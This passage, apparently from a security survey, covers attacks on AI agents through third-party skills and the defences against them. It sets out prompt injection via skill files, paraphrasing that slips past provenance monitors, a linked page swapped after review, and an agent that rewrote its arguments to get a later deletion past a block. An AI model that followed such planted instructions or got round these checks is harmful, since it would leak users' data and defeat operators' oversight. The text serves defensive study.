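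Badhe and Tiwari attribute the remaining successes to paraphrase. When the attack had the model summarize sensitive data before sending it, the string-based labels disappeared. They don't report how many attacks they ran, and an accuracy of two-thirds could come from as few as three cases. The test shows clearly how paraphrasing can defeat a monitor, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

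String matching can often establish where an email address, file path or command came from, because these usually have to arrive intact to work. It is much less reliable for the content of a message, which can be paraphrased. It also can't show what prompted a call when the prompting text left no trace in the arguments, as with the unrequested email to the manager.

### TrustProbe

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, used taint tracking to test agents, not to protect them. Their tool, TrustProbe, looks for ways in which text from a skill can reach a sensitive operation, such as a shell command. It works in four steps:

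1. It finds sensitive operations in an agent's source code and traces the chains of function calls that lead to them. In 11 open-source agents, it found 1,566 such paths.
2. For each path, a language model writes a plausible SKILL.md. TrustProbe adds a *canary*, a marker that appears only in text the skill's author controls.
3. It installs the skill in a fresh session and has the agent use it. If the canary turns up in the arguments of the sensitive operation, and the program took the expected path, the skill's author controlled that argument. Otherwise TrustProbe revises the skill and tries again, within a time limit.
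4. The researchers check separately that the attack had an observable effect, such as a changed test file or a request that reached their own server.

This produced 104 verified vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 let a skill run commands of its author's choice, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five made network requests and one executed code. Every agent had at least one, and OpenClaw had 24. The count treats each path as a separate vulnerability, so several may share one underlying flaw. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with permissive settings that required no approval.

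It is debatable whether all 104 findings are vulnerabilities. In the paper's main example, the user tells the agent to use a skill and follow its instructions, and the agent runs a command that the skill supplies. Many legitimate skills work this way. Wang and colleagues' rule allows text from a skill to reach a sensitive operation only if the text has been validated for that operation, the user has consented to this kind of use, or the text's origin is still on record where the check takes place. The last condition is weak because a record of origin helps only if some rule uses it sensibly. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so a program's origin in a skill makes OpenClaw less likely to require approval.

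Approval settings helped, but not reliably. Eight of the agents had them, and those agents accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. Under the strictest settings that could run without a person present, 31 of the 89 (34.8%) could still be exploited. In some cases the operation wasn't checked against the approval policy, and in others the policy didn't cover it.

The researchers also tested whether it mattered that the text arrived as a skill. They removed each skill's header and pasted the body into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities (31.7%) still worked, including 1 of 24 in OpenClaw and 9 of 13 in Pochi, another of the agents. Skills come with an endorsement that pasted text lacks, even though a user's message should carry more authority than a stranger's file. OpenClaw's system prompt instructs the agent to read the matching skill and follow it, and Kimi Code CLI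 loads an activated skill as the procedure for the current task.

The gap is good evidence that these programs give skill text a privileged role, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. The 104 cases were chosen because they had already succeeded as skills, 29 of them only after revisions tuned to that form of delivery. Agents vary between runs, so some cases might also have failed if rerun as skills, and the researchers did not search for attacks that work better as direct prompts. Replays failed mostly because the agent took a different route through the program or produced different arguments, not because it explicitly refused. So the result shows more about how the harness handles a skill than about how much the model trusts one.

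In another experiment, which matters more for designing a defence, the researchers ran 633 real skills on compatible agents, for 2,963 runs in total. In 743 runs (25.1%), content from the skill reached a sensitive operation along one of the vulnerable paths. A rule against any skill-supplied text in these operations would therefore have interrupted about a quarter of the runs, although this behaviour doesn't make the skills malicious.

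### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two systems from 2025 deal with the labelling problem by controlling what the planning model can read. The first, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, uses two models, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted content and extracts the values the plan needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and applies a policy before every tool call.

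In the paper's example, the plan reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step, because the plan already exists. It could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, but that address would still be labeled as coming from the channel, and the policy could refuse to send to it. The label survives because the interpreter attaches it to the model's entire output without looking for matching words.

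CaMeL checks one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before the first call, against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". This check rejects a plan that breaks a rule before the agent does any work on it. It assumes a loop could repeat any number of times, so it may also reject some safe plans.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model needs a fact from the text, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, which limits the room for a planted instruction. Before each consequential action, FIDES checks the data's labels against a fixed policy.

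With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools. Attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The mechanism for hiding text also reduces task completion. Without the policy checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

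These guarantees assume that the planner's instructions are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues explicitly trust system messages and tool descriptions. Skills don't fit this assumption, because a stranger wrote the text that guides the planner. Hiding that text from the planner would stop the skill from guiding the work, but showing it lets the skill's author help write the plan. CaMeL and FIDES can therefore limit how a web page affects an agent using a benign skill, but they offer much less protection against the skill itself.

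### Checking authority just before a call

Three systems from 2026 accept that untrusted text will influence the planner, and examine each call just before it runs.

**PACE.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, explicitly address agents whose planner reads marketplace skills. Their system handles a proposed call as follows:

1. It freezes the call, so that the arguments can't change during the check.
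2. It compares each argument with earlier values and records a separate origin for each. In the sales example, the address would come from the skill and the body from the sales data.
3. It lists the call's effects, including the resource affected and whether the change lasts.
4. It compares these effects with permissions derived only from the user's request. A skill's text can't create or widen a permission.
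5. It checks whether any recorded flow leads from an untrusted or secret source to an unsafe effect. If so, it has to break that link, for example by blocking the call.

Li and colleagues prove that, in one version of the system, no such flow can complete and every effect has permission. The proof depends on complete and accurate descriptions of what each tool does. It doesn't cover a tool that secretly opens a second connection, or flows that the system fails to record. The system matches secrets in common encodings but misses those that are paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

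All the experiments used a different version, which can restore a call that the flow check blocked if the permission check approved it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover everything the tested system did. The table shows the tested system's results on AgentDojo next to those from the researchers' re-run of CaMeL. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective kind of attack, followed by the benchmark's score for ordinary tasks.

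| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

The CaMeL figures are surprisingly poor, given that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks on the same benchmark with comparable task performance. Li and colleagues used newer models and were promoting a competing system, and the results of such systems depend heavily on the policies written for them. In another of their re-runs, on web tasks, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES (24% to 40%) than with no defence (5% to 19%), probably because FIDES fits the benchmark poorly. These comparisons are better evidence that PACE works on the tested tasks than that earlier systems fail on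 them.

The most informative experiment tested PACE with parts switched on and off, using one model and a smaller set of tasks. On AgentDojo, the flow check and the permission check each stopped every attack when used alone, but the flow check cut the task score from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the permission check left it at 64.6%. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark, the flow check alone cut the score from 66.7% to zero. A rule based mainly on where data came from is nearly unusable because legitimate tasks use outside data all the time. Most of the useful protection came from checking whether the user had authorized the effect.

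Even the complete system halved the AgentDyn score on this smaller set, to 33.3%, although it lost under three points on the full benchmarks. The size of the drop evidently depends on the mix of tasks. In a small test with an attacker that adapted to the defence, PACE stopped all 30 attacks, while 21 succeeded without it. With only 30 attacks tested, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

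*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates who authorized an action from where its data came from. In the paper's example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public DNS record. The value is actually the server's access credential. The agent may have permission to read the file and to update the record, but neither permission covers publishing what the file contains.

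With AGATE, the operator sets permissions outside the conversation. A user's approval of a call covers only the exact arguments, so a changed recipient needs a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A claim in a document that the user has already agreed has no effect. AGATE also stores fingerprints of short passages the agent has read and searches outgoing data for them. No language model takes part in the decision, so persuasive text can't influence it directly. The protection depends on the host sending every relevant action through AGATE, reporting approvals accurately, and allowing AGATE to block actions. One of the three tested harnesses could only record violations.

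Zhang and colleagues report no controlled measurement of how far AGATE reduces attacks. In twelve business scenarios, the attack's target tool call occurred in all twelve on a harness that only recorded and in two on a harness that could block, but the harnesses also differed in other ways. One of those two calls was a legitimate message to the intended recipient. The other involved a false claim that the user had authorized the permanent deletion of emails. After AGATE denied a request, the agent rewrote the arguments, and a later deletion request passed the content check.

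It is also uncertain how much AGATE reduces usability. It denied at least one request in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight denials came from legitimate reuse of content, which is hard to avoid when processing files. The study doesn't report how many of those tasks failed as a result.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lets data inform an agent's actions but not authorize them. For example, if documentation calls an outside address an "audit" endpoint, that doesn't authorize the agent to send reports there. For each proposed action, AIRGuard records the capability, the target, the expected effect and the resource that most directly led to the action. The user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent has to cover the action. A separate risk estimate can make the decision stricter, but it can't authorize an action.

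Qin and colleagues tested four models on AgentTrap, a benchmark of malicious skills and helper files. The system reduced attack success from 13–64% to 3–10%, and completion of harmless tasks fell by at most four percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, attack success fell from 36.3% to 5.5%. On DTAP-150, which covers work with tool servers in areas such as finance and law, attack success fell from 7–27% to 1–6%, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 11 to 18 points. Putting the same policy in the prompt without enforcing it reduced attack success for one model from 22% to only 17%, compared with 4% for the full system.

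Some of this protection comes from permission limits rather than from tracing causes. In two published cases, the attack failed because the agent lacked permission to execute the skill's script, and the same restriction would stop a benign script. Labelling the resource that "most directly" led to an action is also hard when several skills and documents are in the context.

AIRGuard, PACE and AGATE work at the boundary between the agent and its tools, so none of them can be expected to catch a functional counterfeit. SkillDetonate partly covers this gap with markers that follow sensitive data inside a sandbox.

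### A needless call that breaks no rule

The disk-space check that a skill requests in the redaction example reads nothing sensitive, changes nothing and sends nothing anywhere.

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES describe data, so an ordinary policy based on them would not block the check. The FIDES paper mentions attackers who raise costs by making an agent take extra turns, but a label can't show whether a turn was useful. CaMeL would leave out the check if its planner never saw the skill, but it would then also lose the skill's useful instructions.

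The version of PACE with the proof refuses any call that fails its budget check. The tested version has a shortcut that can let a call through even when the authorization or budget check has failed, if the call's effects are reversible and it sends nothing out and leaves no lasting change. An inflated path can consist entirely of such calls. AGATE applies quotas to local work and asks for approval when the agent repeats a request that crosses a protected boundary, but an agent that runs a few different local checks would probably trigger neither. AIRGuard's risk estimate accounts for whether an effect is necessary for the task, but only for sensitive actions.

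Provenance is more useful here for accounting than for blocking, because per-component budgets depend on knowing which component prompted each call. Identifying the component is still difficult, since a call such as a disk check may contain no distinctive text to match. The host can record which skills were loaded at the time, but if there were five, this is only weak evidence. Comparison with clean runs is better evidence.

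### A skill that has to choose the destination

A skill for filing expense claims needs the address of the accounting service. If the user says only "file my expenses," the agent sends financial data to an address from the skill's file, which a stranger wrote. A theft could produce the same data flow, so better tracking cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in whether someone with authority accepted the destination.

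Judging by their designs, the five systems would need different kinds of help to let the honest skill work.

| System | What would permit the filing | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A policy that accepts this skill's file as a source of addresses | A malicious change to the file would pass too |
| FIDES | A format that restricts the skill to a list of approved destinations | Someone has to maintain the list |
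| PACE | A permission that covers the service | The user's short request may not provide one |
| AGATE | The user's approval of the exact call, or the operator's advance permission | The exact approval won't cover next month's claim |
| AIRGuard | Consent from the user, or a policy that covers the destination | A broad policy would cover other uses as well |

Settling the destination when someone approves the skill is better than asking the user at the moment of sending. The reviewer can compare the address with the one the accounting service publishes, and the system only has to check that later calls go there. The approval should apply only to the version of the skill that the reviewer saw. Asking the user is the simplest solution, but it gives little protection if she can't tell the real service's address from a lookalike.

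Even when the destination is approved, a skill can misuse the contents of the claim. It might tell the agent to include a private document, which an accomplice with access to the accounting service could then read. A system that records origins has a good chance of detecting the document if the agent copies it word for word, but a system that relies on matching text will probably miss it if the skill asks for a summary in the comments field.

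## Making sure that what was reviewed is what runs

A reviewer approves one version of a skill, but the agent may run the skill months later, after someone has changed one of its files, a package it depends on or a web page it links to. The reviewer's verdict then no longer applies, even if it was right for the version reviewed. Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Component provenance* is a record of who published a component and exactly which versions were reviewed, installed and run. Unlike run-time provenance, it tracks the component itself from its publisher to the run.

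### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026 the security firm AIR, which later uncovered the TrojanPony campaign, demonstrated the gap with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill offered to build a landing page for a brand using Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the demonstration worked:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and 156 skills. The repository accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the repository's star count.
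2. AIR tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and with those that skills.sh uses. All of them passed it. They examined only the submitted package, which left the setup instructions to a linked page on a domain that AIR controlled. At that point the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation.
3. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with one that instructed agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

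AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this number, and AIR had a commercial interest in it, since the firm used the same report to promote a managed skill marketplace it was launching.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed what he could from the records left on GitHub, including the pull request, its review and the skill file, which was still available in September. He found no malicious code. The instructions would have been reasonable in a legitimate skill for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, because the real Stitch is on a Google domain. A careful reviewer could have read every line and still approved the skill without checking who owned the linked site.

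| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill file contains no malicious code and links to a lookalike domain | Hoppe read the file |
| A marketplace repository accepted the skill | The pull request and review are on GitHub |
| The scanners judge only the submitted package | The Hacker News considers this well established |
| The scanners passed this particular skill | AIR's own tests |
| AIR replaced the page after people had installed the skill | AIR's account, which the skill file cannot confirm |
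| The skill reached 26,000 agents, some of them corporate | AIR's claim only |

The vulnerability is real whatever the true number of agents. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills fetching outside pages are risky, because the pages can change after someone vets the skill.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), published about three weeks earlier, showed a different weakness in scanners. The security company got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of its four skills took less than an hour to think of and build. Better scanners might have caught those skills, but no scanner can inspect a page that the attacker writes after the scan.

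### Hashes and pinned versions

The simplest remedy is to record a hash of the reviewed files and allow the agent to install or run only the version with that hash, which is called *pinning*. A match proves that the files are the ones the reviewer saw, because it is practically impossible to find different files with the same hash. A version number is weaker evidence, since a publisher may be able to put different files under the same number.

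Pinning would have protected people who installed the cloned skills on skills.sh while the skills were still harmless, because the later malicious versions would have had different hashes. It would not have helped against AIR's demonstration, in which only the linked page changed.

A hash also protects only the files used to calculate it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, examined 549 public skills from one Anthropic repository and one OpenAI repository. Of these, 526 included files other than SKILL.md, and a hash of SKILL.md alone would miss any change to those files. An installer can't reliably use SKILL.md to find the other files to hash, because SKILL.md gave the full path of every other file in only 21 of the 526 skills.

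Hashing the whole folder solves this problem but leaves out anything stored elsewhere. In 67 of the 549 skills, Zhu and Wang found links to files in the same repository but outside the skill's own folder. None of the skills declared its dependencies in a header field, and the skill format doesn't require one. These figures describe how the repositories are organized but don't show which files agents load.

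### Publisher signatures

A hash doesn't identify the publisher, so the publisher can sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved these files and that nobody has altered them since.

A signature is much better evidence than a label. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official", and that each marketplace decides whether to police such claims. Skill names are no safer, because nothing reserves a name for its first user. But a signature helps only if the user knows whose key to expect. The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it with its own key, and the signature would have exposed the fake only to users who checked for OpenAI's key.

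A skill with a valid signature can also be out of date. If a publisher fixes a flaw in version 1.4, its signature on version 1.3 is still valid, so an attacker who controls the registry could keep offering the old version. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign anything. The Update Framework, an established system for distributing software updates, protects information about updates even if an attacker obtains some of the keys.

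The agent's host also has to check the component's hash or signature when loading it. Zhu and Wang describe an earlier system, SIGIL, that makes agents load skills through a program that accepts only the audited files. This prevents files changed after the audit from being loaded, but a skill may use other components later in the run.

### A hash of the whole dependency tree

A component's *closure* is the component plus everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a skill for paying invoices. A user authorizes one payment to a particular vendor. The skill relies on a software package, the bank's payment service and a second skill for bank transfers. The tree below is based on their example, with an added script and web page.

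```
invoice-pay 1.3 (skill)
├── SKILL.md
├── pay.py
├── bank-wire 2.1 (another skill)
│   └── iban 4.0 (package)
├── bank.example/payments (remote service, deployment 17)
└── vendor-help.example/setup (web page, fetched during the run)
```

Suppose the author of bank-wire releases version 2.2, which changes the payment's recipient and contacts an analytics service. If invoice-pay always uses the latest version of bank-wire, the next payment will go to the wrong account, even though invoice-pay's own files and signature have not changed since review.

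Zhu and Wang's system, ClosureBound, calculates a hash for the whole tree. Leaving aside the special treatment of circular dependencies, it does this in three steps:

1. It hashes each component v together with its type, location and version, which gives h(v).
2. It hashes each connection e between two components, including the kind of connection and the hashes of both ends, which gives h(e).
3. It combines the hash of the root skill r with sorted lists of all the others: ρ = H(h(r), all h(v), all h(e)).

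A change to the iban package changes its h(v) and therefore ρ. The connections matter because invoice-pay could start calling iban directly instead of through bank-wire, which might bypass a safety check in bank-wire, and a plain list of components would stay the same. Sorting the lists prevents a false alarm when the system finds the same components in a different order.

| Change | Hash of SKILL.md | Hash of the folder | Closure hash |
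|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| pay.py | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| bank-wire 2.1 to 2.2 | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Contents of the iban package | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Bank moves to deployment 18 and reports it | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Bank changes its software but still reports deployment 17 | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Text of the web page | Misses | Misses | Misses, if the closure contains only the address |

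A matching closure hash proves that every component in the tree still has its recorded identity. This guarantee is weaker for remote services than for files, because many services give no evidence of which program they are running, even if their address and the description of their functions are stable. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes a server's list of tools easier to compare over time, but a server can keep the same list while changing what its tools do.

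### Checking again just before the effect

Dependencies can also change after loading, so ClosureBound ties the user's permission to one closure hash and to limits such as the recipient and the maximum amount. The skill's text can't extend these limits. The system checks the tree when it prepares the payment and again just before the payment becomes final. If the hash has changed, the system refuses the payment or asks for new authorization. It applies the same limits whether the agent pays through a tool, a shell command or a browser, if the operator has set it up to recognize payments made in each way.

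Zhu and Wang tested the full design and several weaker versions on 40 constructed cases, of which 32 were unsafe and 8 benign.

| Checks applied | Unsafe cases allowed |
|---|---|
| Identity of the root skill | 26 of 32 |
| Closure hash at loading | 20 of 32 |
| Effect only, just before it happens | 16 of 32 |
| Closure and effect, during preparation | 8 of 32 |
| ClosureBound, with the final check | 0 of 32 |

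ClosureBound also handled all eight benign cases as intended. The results show that the design is consistent and that its parts do different jobs, but they aren't detection rates. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases alongside the program, and each weaker version fails because it lacks a check that some cases require. Twelve of the unsafe cases involve effects or permissions, such as a changed amount or an expired authorization, which hashing the components could not detect.

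The test involved no language model, live package registry or remote service. An evaluation took about 0.12 milliseconds, but this excludes looking up the current components and checking signatures, which would probably take most of the time in practice. Accentrust, the company behind the work, has not released the program, so other researchers can't repeat the test. The proofs assume that the closure includes every component that matters and that the agent cannot bypass the monitor.

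### Content fetched during the run

Those assumptions are hard to satisfy in a case like AIR's. The link was in the skill's prose, so a system that looked only for declared packages would have left the page out of the closure. If the system had found the link but recorded only the address, the hash would still have matched after AIR replaced the page. The script that agents then downloaded could have been written after the hash was calculated.

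In its strict mode, ClosureBound refuses to authorize a run unless it has identified everything the run may load, or enclosed it in something that it can identify, such as a fixed container. That would stop a skill like AIR's, but it would also stop many honest skills. Operators have three narrower options:

- *Block the fetch.* The host allows connections only to approved addresses. This works if the reviewer notices that the domain doesn't belong to Google.
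- *Bind the content.* The reviewer saves a copy of the page with the skill, and the agent reads only that copy. Alternatively, the host can compare the live page with the hash of the reviewed one, but then even a corrected typo would cause a refusal.
- *Block what follows.* The agent may read the current page but may not install or run anything that has not been reviewed.

Binding suits installation instructions, because a reviewer can approve a fixed copy. It doesn't work for a bank balance or an exchange rate, because the agent needs the current value. For those, the host has to limit what the reply can influence, for example with run-time provenance checks.

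### A bill of materials for each run

Software companies use a bill of materials to list the components in a product. A similar list of installed skills would be a poor record of a particular run, because an agent may load only two of fifty. Xia and colleagues therefore propose a *Runtime Skill Bill of Materials*, or Skill-BOM, for each run. It would record which skills the agent could see, which it activated and which the host excluded. It would also record each skill's source and version, any other skills that skill loaded, and the relevant permission decisions.

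The host could write this record during the run or reconstruct it afterwards from other logs. Reconstructing it requires less new software but only works if the logs include skills, and the Codex logs in Gao's tests did not. Snowflake's Cortex Agents record which skill the agent selected, with its input and result, but someone still has to match this information to the exact version of the skill.

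A Skill-BOM can show that a version was used in a run, but not that it caused a particular action. It is mainly useful after a problem is discovered. If bank-wire 2.2 turns out to be malicious, an operator can find every run that used it and check those payments. In AIR's case, the Skill-BOM would list the same version of brand-landingpage before and after the page was replaced, so it would reveal the change only if it also included hashes of fetched pages. Xia and colleagues warn that incomplete records can create false assurance.

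The paper presents the complete Skill-BOM as a proposal that combines existing mechanisms, and there are no results yet on how well it works. The paper also compares eight existing systems with its wider design. Of the 15 responsibilities that were only partly met or not clearly met, 14 concerned evidence and feedback, the area that includes records like the Skill-BOM.

### Signed records of earlier runs

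A signed record of an earlier run can help an agent judge instructions that someone may have altered. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this idea to shared workflows, which are step-by-step procedures that a central service derives from many agents' past runs. An attacker who breaks into the service could change a procedure for everyone who downloads it.

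Each agent in their system signs the record of its run before uploading it. The service filters out records that look anomalous and builds workflows from the rest. An agent that downloads a workflow also receives some of the signed records and checks their signatures. A language model then compares each step v of the workflow with n records. The share of records that support the step is

α = (number of records consistent with v) / n.

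The agent accepts the step only if α exceeds a set threshold and the order of operations matches. When a workflow branches, the agent downloads records only for the branch it takes.

Without this protection, altered workflows reduced the agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points. The system detected 80% of altered workflows on average, compared with 47% for the best alternative, but it also rejected about 15% of unaltered ones. A second table gives an average detection rate of 77.5% for what appears to be the same setup, although all the other figures are identical. If both tables describe the same test, at least one contains an error. Detection improved as the number of supporting records rose to about ten, and changed little after that.

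The experiments used small models (7 to 13 billion parameters) on mathematics, programming and fact-checking problems. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so they did not test altered workflows that return the right answer but also upload a file. A comparison with earlier runs might reveal the upload if it appears as a step in the workflow, but not if it is hidden in a script and the records describe only the script's input and output.

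A signature on a run record proves who submitted it and that it has not changed since, but a dishonest agent can still sign a false record. The method therefore relies on most signers being honest. On an open registry, one person could create many signers, much as a few accounts published most of the malicious skills on ClawHub. An honest majority is more plausible inside a company that issues the keys itself.

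### Known origin, unknown behaviour

A signature proves a component's origin, but neither a signature nor a hash proves that the component behaves well. AIR could have signed its skill under its own name, and a pinned functional counterfeit will do the same harm in every run. Zhu and Wang state that a malicious package with a fixed identity remains malicious.

Identity checks preserve the result of a review, including its mistakes. If a review catches 88% of malicious skills, as Lan and Xiao's method did in their test, pinning keeps the other 12% running exactly as approved. But without identity checks, a correct approval may soon apply to code that nobody has reviewed. Signatures also let an operator find and block everything signed with the same key once someone discovers bad behaviour.

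Pinning guards only against later changes. Most of the malicious tool servers in OX Security's data were malicious from the first observed version, so without a good initial review, pinning could have protected users from only a small minority of them.

### Security fixes that arrive late

Pinning also blocks good changes. If a package has a flaw that attackers are already using, an agent pinned to the reviewed version stays vulnerable until someone approves the repaired one. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this drawback, which grows with the size of the closure. Suppose a skill has 20 dependencies, each with an independent 1 in 30 chance of being updated on any given day. The chance that none of them changes is (29/30)²⁰ ≈ 0.51, so the latest closure changes about every other day. A user who has to approve a new closure that often will probably stop reading the requests.

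ClosureBound can reduce this work by showing the reviewer which components and permitted effects have changed. An operator can also approve a range of versions in advance. This brings fixes in sooner, but it means trusting code that nobody has reviewed. A rule that always accepts the latest version would remove the protection altogether. A range is easier to justify for a package that only formats account numbers than for one that can set a payment's recipient.

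Operators can also block a bad version without installing a new one. A host that pins versions can still check a list of withdrawn versions before each run and refuse to use any version on it. Users then lose the component until someone has reviewed the repaired version, but they aren't exposed to the known flaw. Such a list would also have helped people who had already installed the malicious clones from skills.sh.

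## How much to trust a third-party component

A host that knows exactly which version of a skill it is running and who signed it must still decide what the skill may do. A *trust model* is a rule for making that decision. It uses the evidence about a component to determine which actions the agent may take while using that component, which need someone's approval, and which the host refuses.

Most agents already have a crude rule for how much to trust a component. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw treated every loaded skill as if the operator had installed it and it reflected the operator's intent. The only evidence for this was that the skill was installed, and the skill ran with the operator's own privileges. A stricter rule needs better evidence, narrower permissions, or both.

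### Popularity and review

A user first sees a skill's stars, comments and download count, but most skills have little of this evidence. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) analysed three snapshots of ClawHub and found that 77.86% of skills had no stars and no comments, while the top 10% received 46.93% of all downloads. Attackers can also fake these signals, as the publisher of the false Privacy Filter probably did. Even genuine counts can mislead, since the clones on skills.sh collected installs while still harmless. Li and colleagues add that no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so a publisher with a bad reputation can start again under a new name.

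Review before publication is better evidence. For ChatGPT Plugins, this review included both automated and human checks. The major skill marketplaces don't require review before publication, although ClawHub runs automated scans.

Agent makers mostly let users decide how much to trust a third-party component. Li and colleagues quote Anthropic's advice to "only install Skills from trusted sources", which doesn't help users who can't tell which sources to trust. OpenClaw advises users in its documentation to read third-party skills before enabling them, but many users can't read code. A requirement that applied to every agent would probably have to come from the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that now manages the skill standard.

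### What scanners detect

A static scanner reads a skill's files without running them. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built one that combines five checks into a single score. It looks for dangerous commands, statistical signs of hidden data, flows from sensitive files to the network, unusual combinations of software libraries, and code that doesn't match the skill's description. They tested it on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting an attack into a benign skill. The scanner detected 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate depended heavily on the type of attack.

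| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 93% |
| Concealing a payload in other data | 28 | 93% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Downloading and running a remote script | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

Data theft is easy to detect because the code has to read data, often encodes it, and then sends it out. Deleting a project folder is harder to detect because it uses the same commands as a legitimate clean-up script. With only 11 samples, the true detection rate for file destruction could still be as high as about a quarter. The 28% is more worrying in practice, because downloading and running outside code was the most common technique in the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in real marketplaces.

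When Chen and colleagues scanned 138,133 real SKILL.md files, the scanner flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools.

Scanners also disagree with one another. The three that Xiong and Zhang compared gave conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered (38%). If each skill has one correct verdict, at least one scanner was wrong in every disputed case, so their average error rate was at least 23,702 / (3 × 61,990), or about 13%. Some of the disagreement may be because scanners look for different things. A paper cited in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares VirusTotal, static analysis and a tool called SkillSpector on ClawHub, and a malware service may not check for the same problems as a program that searches for risky code.

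Trail of Bits and AIR have both got test skills past current scanners, so a clean scan is a weak reason to grant a permission. A warning still justifies a closer look.

### Declared and actual behaviour

Comparing a skill's declared capabilities with what its code and instructions do gives more specific evidence. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* presents a method for this called *behavioral integrity verification*. It uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials and sending data over the network. The method extracts the declared capabilities from the skill's metadata and descriptions. It extracts the actual ones from the code, using program analysis, and from the instructions, using a language model.

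A skill fails if it does something it didn't declare, which can be dangerous, or if it declares something it never does, which is almost always harmless. Unit 42 applied the method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry in early 2026 and found 250,706 mismatches, with at least one in 39,933 skills (80.0%).

Most of the mismatches probably came from carelessness. Unit 42 classified 163,754 of them by cause. It attributed 81.1% to developer oversight, mainly documentation errors, and the other 18.9% to adversarial intent. These are percentages of the classified mismatches, not of skills.

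Unit 42 reports that 5.0% of skills contained multi-stage attack chains, 16.8% had simpler adversarial mismatches, and 72.5% were benign but had declarations that needed updating. These groups add up to 94.3% of the registry, but only 80.0% of skills had any mismatch, so the benign group must include skills with nothing to update. The two adversarial groups would contain nearly 10,900 skills, about nine times the highest count of malicious ClawHub packages from other investigators. Unit 42 describes the flagged skills as candidates for review, so they are not confirmed malware.

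Unit 42's classifier labeled 96% of undeclared attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions as adversarial, compared with 56% of undeclared uses of credentials and 10% of undeclared file operations. A registry with few reviewers could start by reviewing the first two.

The secret upload in the redaction example would fail this check if the analysis found the network request. The declared telemetry would pass, and the needless health checks probably would too if the skill had declared that it runs commands. Unit 42 acknowledges that disguised code can escape the analysis, and that an attacker who knows the method could write a description that misleads the language model.

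### Untrusted until verified

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a trust model in which a skill is untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it has a valid signature or comes from a respected registry. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the reference implementation.

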